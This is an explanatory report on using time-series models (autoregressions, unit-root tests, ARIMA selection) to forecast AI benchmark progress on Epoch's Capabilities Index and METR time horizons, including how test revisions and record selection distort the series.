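# Time series models for forecasting AI benchmark progress when the trend can break

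## What is being forecast, and what the models assume

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity from its own past values. Economists use it for inflation and output, and banks use it for the risk in share prices. In artificial intelligence, the quantity is usually the best AI system's score on a benchmark next quarter or next year. The data are hard to work with because the records cover only a few years, new systems come out at uneven intervals, testers revise their tests, and the pace of improvement has probably changed at least once since 2023.

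The word "model" has two meanings in this subject. An AI model is a system such as GPT-5 or Claude. A statistical model is an equation that a forecaster fits to data.

### The series

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is often the percentage of tasks a model solves. A frontier series tracks the best score any AI model has reached by each date, so it can only stay level or rise.

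A single benchmark gives a poor long-run series of frontier performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models of different ability can all score 0% on a benchmark that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy. Only scores between these extremes distinguish models, and AI models pass through that range quickly. Two measures avoid this problem.

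One quantity being forecast is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each AI model. The scale has no natural unit, so at launch Epoch fixed it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On 11 November 2026 the record was 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set it two days earlier, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That single release raised the record by about a quarter of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

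The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each one:

P(success) = logistic( k · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures human working time, regardless of how long the AI model takes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities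 again* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, but cautions against taking the exact number literally.

Since then, frontier models have improved and the test has changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

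A forecast of either series predicts only that series, not useful work in general. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than at 50%. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, so the measured horizon depends heavily on whose time is used for t. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

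### The equation

An autoregression predicts a series from its own previous value. The simplest one is

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + e(t)

where y(t) is the value now, y(t−1) is the value one step earlier, and c is a constant. The last term, e(t), is the innovation: the part of the observation that the equation could not predict from the past. Suppose the prediction for the next ECI record had been 172, and the record came in at 174. The increment (the change from the previous observation, 169) is 5 points, and the innovation is 2.

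The coefficient φ (phi) determines how long the effect of an innovation lasts. With φ = 0.8, an innovation of 5 points adds 5 points now, 4 at the next step, 3.2 at the one after, and about half a point ten steps on. As long as φ lies between −1 and 1, these effects die away and the series keeps returning towards c/(1−φ). If the innovations also keep the same variance, the series settles into a stationary state, in which its mean, variance and autocorrelations (the correlations with its own earlier values) do not change over time.

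At φ = 1 nothing dies away. The 5 points stay in the series for good, and the series has what statisticians call a unit root. Moving y(t−1) to the left-hand side leaves

y(t) − y(t−1) = c + e(t)

so that c is now the drift, the average rise per step. A forecaster has to difference such a series, which means working with its increments instead of its levels, before it can be stationary.

The record ECI keeps climbing, so its level is not stationary. It may follow a fixed trend line, with deviations that fade because they follow an autoregression with φ below 1. Or it may have a unit root with upward drift, and no line to return to. The two are impossible to tell apart by eye on a chart of a couple of dozen records, but they give different forecasts. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend. If deviations fade, later records will return to the trend line, and the surplus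 is no reason to raise a forecast for 2028. If the series has a unit root, the surplus is permanent and raises every later forecast by the same amount.

If the series varies around a known trend line, the likely forecast error levels off as the forecast reaches further ahead. With a unit root and a known drift, the variance of the error instead grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a forecast four times as far ahead has a range twice as wide.

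These models usually also assume that innovations are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the direction or size of the next. AI data give reasons to doubt this. A training technique that spreads from one laboratory to others can produce a run of upward surprises. Measurement errors are also correlated. Kwa and colleagues note that all their AI models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy batch raises every model's horizon. A forecaster who treats such errors as independent counts the same evidence several times and becomes overconfident.

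An ARX model adds to the autoregression a term b·x(t) for an explanatory variable from outside the series, such as the computing power used to train the leading AI model, so that part of the rise is attributed to that variable instead of to the constant c. A GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) model adds a second equation, σ²(t) = ω + α·e(t−1)² + β·σ²(t−1), which makes the variance of the next innovation depend on the last squared innovation and the last variance. A large innovation therefore widens the range of the next forecast. GARCH drops part of the independence assumption, because past innovations help predict the likely size of the next one, though not its direction.

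### Four events that look alike

A new record well above the old path can mean several things, and they call for different forecasts.

It may be a one-off jump, in which a single AI model lands far above the path but the path itself does not change. In most series, the next observation would drop back. A frontier series cannot drop, so it jumps and then stays flat until ordinary progress catches up. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a likely case. The July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a "record run" for it at the top of the ECI. However, scores for AI models from before 2023 are sparse, so the path that GPT-4 jumped from is uncertain.

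In a level shift, the series moves up and then continues at its old rate from the higher level. Under a unit root every innovation does this, so whether φ equals 1 is largely a question of whether jumps last. The rise at Claude Fable 5.2 may be a level shift. Bogaart and colleagues call it notable but "just one data point", and one point is not enough to tell. It was a level shift if the next records climb from 174 at the old pace, and a one-off jump if they stall for a while.

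A change of slope is a change in the drift itself. The gap between the new path and the old one starts small and keeps growing, so this break matters the most of the four for a long forecast and is the hardest to see early. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one to April 2024, after which the record ECI rose about 90% faster. A newer one may have occurred at a single company, Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusions about that speed-up because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as they disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI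 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A measurement break occurs when testers change the test or the scoring while the AI models stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower values for older models and higher values for recent ones made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

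The ECI has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 points, while the November newsletter gives it 169. Epoch moved to a new statistical method between the two publications. Bogaart and colleagues put the average effect of the new method at only about one point, so new benchmark results may account for some of the difference. A forecaster who compares Fable 5.2's score of 174 with Astra's older score of 166 will see a gain of 8 points, although the like-for-like gain is 5.

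### How people forecast now

Most published forecasts use a simpler method, which is to fit a straight line or a growth curve to scores plotted against release dates and extend it. For time horizons, forecasters fit the line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues did this by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared gaps between the points and the line, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). By extending the trend, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Ho and colleagues project their capability scores forward in the same way and call the result a naive forecast.

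When the trend line seems to bend, people tend to fit two lines or adjust by judgement. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates from METR's chart that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. This prediction is based on an argument about budgets rather than on the fitted lines.

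*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an example of a forecast that combines a trend line with judgement. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. About a month later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Reaching the median forecast required about 2.3 doublings over the year, and this single release had delivered 1.3 of them. The essay treats this as a sign that the forecast was too low. However, the trend line alone does not show how far new results normally fall from it, so it is hard to tell whether the new estimate reflected ordinary variation, a noisy measurement or a faster trend.

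A literature search found no published study that fits an ARX-GARCH model to frontier benchmark scores, though laboratories or trading firms may have tried it privately. This absence is consistent with *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which describes a young field that uses a narrow set of methods. Language models largely drafted this report from the research organisation RAND, and researchers checked and revised it. It recommends bringing in econometricians and calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

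There may well be too little data to fit the full ARX-GARCH model. Its equations are still worth knowing, because a fitted line also makes assumptions, most of them unstated. For example, Kwa and colleagues computed their interval of 166 to 240 days by resampling task families, tasks and runs. METR explains that its intervals concern the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. The interval therefore measures how far the slope depends on the choice of tasks, and doesn't account for the possibility that the slope will change next year. Kwa and colleagues do warn that future changes in the trend could upset the extrapolation, but they don't quantify that risk, so readers are more likely to remember the interval than the warning.

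A straight line with independent errors is equivalent to an autoregression of the deviations from the line with φ set to 0. It has no explanatory variable besides the date, the same variance in every period, and a constant drift. A forecaster could change any of these assumptions. With φ at 0, the amount by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the trend doesn't affect the forecast of the next record, except by tilting the line slightly when the forecaster refits it. If φ is 1 instead, the whole amount carries over. Even if the ECI series is too short to determine φ, a forecaster can run both versions and see how much the 2028 forecast changes.

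## Turning benchmark scores into a time series

Benchmark results come as a list of AI models, release dates and scores. To turn the list into a time series, a forecaster has to choose a scale, decide whether to combine benchmarks, pick which AI models to keep, and deal with changes in the tests. These choices determine the increments that any equation is later fitted to, and a poor choice can create a false trend break or hide a real one.

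### Percentages and logits

Percentage scores are awkward to forecast because they can't exceed 100. A forecast with a constant drift of 5 points a month will eventually pass that limit. Equal steps in percentage points can also represent different amounts of improvement. An AI model that goes from 50% to 55% has eliminated a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 94% to 99% has eliminated five-sixths of them.

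The usual remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the score written as a fraction. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function in METR's curve. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and the scale has no limit in either direction. Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to its logit, while raising it from 94% to 99% adds 1.8.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It was 48% in May 2026.

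| Date | Best score | Logit | Points gained per month | Logits gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 | | |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 12.4 | 0.95 |

Progress sped up on both scales, by a factor of 2.9 in points and 3.3 in logits. But the last score comes from a different version of the test, so the series has a measurement break in its steepest stretch. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The corrections came from an audit of the whole FrontierMath collection, described in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

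Some of those errors may not have changed any score, but where the answer key was wrong, a correct solution counted as a failure. If this was true of a fifth of the original problems, the 48% would be 60% of the sound problems, with a logit of 0.4, and the 5% would be about 6%. The speed-up after May would then be smaller, with the gain falling to 0.83 logits a month, or 2.7 times the earlier rate.

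Logits also magnify small differences near the ends of the scale. On 43 problems, missing one gives a logit of 3.7 and missing two gives 3.0. That difference equals two and a half months of progress at the rate before May 2026. In the middle of the range, one problem moves the logit by only 0.09. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the forecaster has to cap it. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets scores below 0.1% to 0.1% and scores above 99.9% to 99.9%, according to its *Methodology*. With that cap, solving the last problem would add 3.2 logits to the FrontierMath series.

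The range of achievable scores on a test may also be narrower than 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%. A forecaster who knows these limits can rescale the scores so that the limits become 0% and 100% before taking logits.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

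A logit series still ends when AI models saturate the benchmark. To get a longer one, Ho and colleagues gave every AI model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ( α(C − D) )

In the equation score = σ(α(C − D)), σ is the logistic function, C is an AI model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with C − D. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Taking logits of both sides gives logit(score) = α(C − D), so the logit series for a single benchmark applies the same equation to one test.

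For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath at the same reasoning setting. GPT-5 mini has one value of C, so in the equation the difference must come from the benchmarks. A benchmark's slope matters as well as its difficulty. Epoch estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both the WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. An AI model therefore needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

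Benchmarks can be joined if some of the same AI models have taken them. When several AI models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, the forecaster can use their scores to estimate how much harder the second test is. The forecaster can then compare an AI model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of AI model and benchmark. They excluded AI models with results on three benchmarks or fewer and estimated C, D and α together by least squares, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Their equation included no release dates or data on computing power, so they found the steady rise of C over time rather than assuming it.

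The equation doesn't fix the units. Predicted scores stay the same if every C and D increases by the same amount, or if every C and D doubles while every α halves. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The same two models score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. The paper's frontier trend of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

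Epoch now estimates the index with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model instead of a single best fit. It includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks best distinguish between models. The values of the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed and so have no uncertainty, and every other AI model's range is relative to them.

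The biggest assumption is that one number can describe an AI model's ability at everything. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot, and that they used a single number for simplicity. The equation still fits fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, its errors tend to differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. When the record passes from one company to another, part of the increment may therefore reflect the mix of benchmarks.

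The weights in that mix are partly accidental. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on C. Epoch AI avoided this problem in a separate mathematics index by applying the same kind of equation to individual questions, but most benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Epoch warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that its official indices for single fields cannot be used to assess long-term trends, because it calculates them by a different procedure.

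### The dispute over the vertical axis

Progress since late 2024 looks like a straight line on a chart of the ECI but like a steepening curve on a chart of time horizons in hours. The two charts show largely the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that an exponential function of their capability scores fits METR's horizons well (R² = 0.85). In that formula, each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so their trend of 0.55 units a year means the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year. Taking the logarithm of the horizon makes this growth a straight line too.

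It is less clear that either scale has equal steps. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But this spacing comes from the logistic curve that Epoch assumes for every benchmark. A different S-shaped curve could rank the AI models in nearly the same order but space them differently.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit gain on MMLU went with a gain on MMLU-Pro of 0.98 units in logits, 1.31 in percentage points, and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. Depending on the scale, the same six pairs of scores can therefore show about equal progress on the two tests or about twice as much on the newer one.

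Hours are meaningful outside the test, but multiplying a time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

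They also found that their estimates of each AI model's underlying ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own re-estimated horizons do. This makes METR's series more useful to a forecaster, because it may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

A forecaster can protect against a bad choice of axis by repeating the analysis on a second one. The FrontierMath speed-up appears in both points and logits, so choosing one over the other did not create it. A speed-up that appears in hours but disappears in log hours is exponential growth at a constant rate. But the check fails if both series share a flaw. Many newer benchmarks reward step-by-step reasoning, which developers have trained AI models to do since 2024. This could have steepened both the ECI and time-horizon trends.

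### Which AI models to include

The ECI covers many AI models that were never close to the frontier. A forecaster can keep only the record-setters, follow the named releases of one product line, or write down the standing record every day. The record series looks like this, using scores that Epoch AI published in early September 2026:

| Release date | AI model | ECI | Increment | Days since last record |
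|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | | |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
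| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
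| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

That makes 18 records and 17 increments in a little over three years. The gaps between records range from 16 days to almost a year, so an increment is hard to interpret without the time it took. The series omits the later records of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 because their November figures come from Epoch's new method.

Choosing only records means that no increment can be negative, so the increments do not follow the symmetrical bell curve that many statistical tests assume. Many increments are also small compared with the measurement error. Of the 17 models that broke a record, 15 have a 90% interval (the other two are the anchors), and 10 of those intervals include the previous record. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, but its interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Errors that two models share partly cancel in a comparison,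 so the models' order may be more certain than these intervals suggest.

Records also tend to be too high, because the top score usually belongs to an AI model that is strong and also had a favourable measurement error. Claude Fable 5's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. If four laboratories had equally capable AI models with independent errors of that size, the best of their four scores would on average be 2 points above their true score. With two laboratories, the excess would be about 1 point. The record could therefore rise by a point just because two more laboratories caught up. An overestimated record is also harder to beat, so the next increment tends to be smaller, which the forecaster may mistake for a slowdown.

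A series that follows named releases does not select models by score, so it keeps the drops in score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 144.6 in its March 2025 edition, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. The record series includes only the March edition, because o3 had moved ahead before the other two came out. But names are not consistent either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day with scores of 158.7 and 161.7, so the choice between them moves the series by 3 points. The type of model makes an even bigger difference. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason step by step before they answer.

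The third option, a daily series, carries each record forward until the next one arrives. Of its 1,183 daily increments, 1,166 are zero, so the 17 jumps still contain all the information. Treating the zeros as new observations makes the series look extremely calm between releases, even though nobody measured anything new.

Drawing straight lines between records is worse than carrying each record forward, because it adds false precision. The records rose by an average of 11.2 points a year. The textbook formula gives that average a standard error of 3.5 points when applied to the daily increments of the carried-forward series, but only 0.34 points when applied to those of the interpolated series. Both series rest on the same evidence, so the extra precision comes entirely from the invented points. Interpolation also uses scores from the future. The interpolated value for February 2025 depends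 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which did not exist until the end of March, so a test of past forecasts on this series would make the forecasts look too accurate.

A forecaster can avoid both problems by keeping the 17 increments together with their gaps and expecting a larger rise after a longer gap.

### When the test changes

Scores from a new version of a test can continue an old series only if testers have run enough AI models on both versions to link them. Costa examined such a link for METR's time horizons, using seven AI models with results on both version 1.0 of the task suite and version 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026. The equation was

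log₂(new horizon) = a + b · log₂(old horizon)

If b were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor, so the series would jump once but keep the same doubling time. Costa estimated b at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). With that slope, a doubling on the old suite becomes a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. The old doubling time of 109 days becomes about 90, close to the 89 that METR reported. Because the revision changed the slope as well as the level, subtracting a constant would not repair the break.

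Seven AI models are a small sample for estimating the slope, which ranges from 1.13 to 1.28 when one model at a time is left out. Costa calculates that, with seven shared models, the method would reliably detect a departure from 1 only if it were at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 shared models. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR estimated them with error too.

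A series can change even when the tasks stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimation method and lowered its values for recent AI models by up to 20%, as it reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. A forecaster who had saved the February values and added only new releases after the correction would have seen a false stall of up to a month. Nguyen and Fithian's refit also changed the estimates, and for some AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new values fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

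Sometimes a test yields only a bound. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", near the limit of what its suite could then measure. Statisticians call such a value censored, and recording it as exactly 16 hours would make progress look slower than it may have been. METR described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A forecaster can fit the series once with each of these figures and once with none to see whether the forecast changes.

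The ECI changes more often than METR's suite, and less visibly. Epoch estimates all its scores together, so a new result for one AI model can slightly shift the score of another whose own results haven't changed. Economists have the same problem with national output, which statistical offices revise for years. They call each dated copy of the data a vintage. It is safest to take every value in a series from the same vintage, and to save old vintages so that anyone who later checks a June forecast can use the scores that were available in June.

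### How much independent evidence there is

The 17 increments are not 17 separate pieces of evidence about the speed of progress. OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, often with close relatives such as o3 and o3-pro, or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. When n observations all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With 17 increments and a correlation of only 0.2, that comes to about four. Nobody knows the true correlation, but even a modest one matters a great deal in a series this short.

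METR's time horizons share tasks as well as laboratories. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and for 29% of the tasks, an expert estimated the human time because METR lacked enough valid timed attempts. Running the same AI model on the same task again adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, compared with the actual share of 83%.

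Some shared errors do not affect the trend. If METR's human times were all 30% too long, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the error would cancel in the increments of the logarithm. But a percentage error that grows with task length would make progress look too fast or too slow across all AI models, and adding more models would not reveal it.

A second measure helps only if it comes from a different source. Costa collected 71 quantitative results and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR's version 1.1 programme. The collection has sixteen sources, but by a standard measure of concentration (the sum of the squared shares) it is only as varied as one with 1.85 equally large sources. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint that covers a chosen sample of 62 AI models. Costa selected them partly to try to relate METR's horizons to training compute (which is missing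 for many of them), so a high share for METR was likely from the start. The ECI offers a partly separate check, since METR's time horizon was not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. However, it covers many of the same AI models and includes many software tasks, so agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements.

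## Fitting an autoregressive model to a short series

A forecaster with 16 or 17 increments can estimate two or three parameters before the estimates become too noisy to use. The three are the drift, the typical size of an innovation, and φ, which determines whether the series returns to a trend line or keeps every deviation permanently.

### A trend line or a random walk

In a trend-stationary model, the series wanders away from a fixed line and comes back to it:

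y(t) = a + μt + u(t), with u(t) = φ·u(t−1) + e(t)

Here a + μt is the line, u(t) is the deviation from it, and φ lies between −1 and 1. Setting φ to 1 turns the same equations into a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + e(t)

Suppose the innovations have a standard deviation of 1 point and the forecaster knows every parameter. The typical error one step ahead is 1 point in both models. With φ = 0.8, it grows to 1.5 points after four steps and 1.7 after sixteen. In the random walk, it grows to 2 points after four steps and 4 after sixteen.

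In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and that adds an error of its own. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, split the error of a random-walk forecast into two parts. Innovations that arrive after the forecast date add up, contributing a variance of s²h over h steps, where s is the standard deviation of one innovation. The estimated drift is an average of m past increments, so its variance is s²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake about the drift at every step, which contributes s²h²/m. Together:

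forecast variance = s²( h + h²/m )

Estimating the drift from 16 past increments makes the forecast variance one sixteenth larger at one step ahead, and twice as large at sixteen steps, as it would be if the drift were known. In general, the variance doubles when the number of steps ahead equals the number of past increments.

The forecaster also has to estimate s, so the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. A 95% range extends 2.13 standard errors to each side with 16 increments and 2.78 with five, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution.

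### Choosing the order

Statisticians label models of this kind ARIMA(p,d,q). The p is the number of earlier values in the equation, d is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and q is the number of earlier innovations. A random walk with drift is an ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, and the trend-stationary model above is an ARIMA(1,0,0) around a line. Setting q to 1 adds a moving-average term:

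increment(t) = μ + e(t) + θ·e(t−1)

If θ (theta) is positive, an upward surprise tends to come before another above-average increment.

Extra terms never worsen the fit to past data, even when they describe only noise. To allow for this, forecasters often choose p and q by the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = −2·log L + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1)

L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted model. Here k is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance, and n is the number of observations. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest value.

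The last term corrects for small samples. With 16 increments, going from two parameters to three raises the penalty by 3.1, and going from four to five raises it by 4.4, whereas each step would add only 2 without the correction. Adding an autoregressive term to the random walk with drift therefore lowers AICc only if neighbouring increments have a correlation of at least about 0.42. AICc will usually select the plain random walk with drift even when neighbouring increments are moderately correlated. This selection means that the data can't support another term, but it doesn't show that the term is zero.

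AICc also can't choose d. Differencing turns 17 levels into 16 increments, so the two likelihoods describe different data and are not comparable.

### Tests for a unit root

The usual way to choose d is to test for a unit root. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test starts from the equation

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + bt + γ·y(t−1) + (past increments) + e(t)

where γ equals φ − 1. The null hypothesis, which the forecaster keeps unless the data contradict it strongly, is that γ is 0 and the series has a unit root. A clearly negative γ means that the series falls back after a high value. The forecaster divides the estimate of γ by its standard error, but can't use the ordinary cut-off of about −1.6. Under a unit root the ratio is usually well below zero, so the 5% cut-off is about −3.7 with 17 observations.

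The KPSS (Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin) test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary around its trend. The forecaster fits a line, keeps a running total of the deviations from it, and checks how far that total strays from zero. The total gets large in a random walk, which spends long stretches above or below the line, because the deviations don't cancel as quickly as they do in a stationary series.

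Ideally the two tests agree, and the forecaster rejects one null hypothesis and keeps the other. In short series, though, both tests have little power, so the forecaster will seldom reject a null hypothesis even when it is false. If the true φ is 0.8 and the series has 17 observations, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.15. The true φ is then about 1.4 standard errors below 1, far short of the 3.7 needed to reject a unit root. Farmer and Lafond, whose series often had only 15 or 20 points, judged most of them much too short for unit-root tests to be effective.

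The record ECI has the same problem. Both tests need evenly spaced data, and taking the standing record at the end of each quarter from March 2023 to June 2026 gives 14 values. The scores come from Epoch AI's study of how long GPT-4 led the index. In the simplest ADF test, which includes no past increments, the statistic is −2.6, above the cut-off of about −3.8, so the test does not reject a unit root. The KPSS statistic is 0.12, below the cut-off of 0.146, so that test does not reject stationarity either.

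Even that result depends on the KPSS calculation's allowance for correlation between neighbouring deviations, which here covers two quarters, following a common rule of thumb. Without the allowance, the statistic is 0.22 and the forecaster would reject stationarity. If a test doesn't allow for a change of slope, a trend-stationary series with such a break can also look like a random walk.

### Why estimates of φ come out too low

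A forecaster might skip the tests, estimate φ, and use whatever comes out. In a short series that estimate is too low on average. When the forecaster also estimates the mean, the bias is approximately

−(1 + 3φ)/n

For φ = 0.9 and n = 17, the bias in the estimate of φ is −3.7/17, or −0.22, so the average estimate is 0.68. The bias arises because the mean is estimated from the same few observations as φ. The estimated mean always lies in the middle of those observations, so the series seems to return to its mean more readily than it does.

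A deviation from the trend takes six or seven steps to halve when the coefficient is 0.9, but fewer than two when it is 0.68. A forecaster who used 0.68 instead of 0.9 would expect most of a new record's surplus over the trend to vanish within a few releases, and would set the limit on the long-run forecast error about 40% too low.

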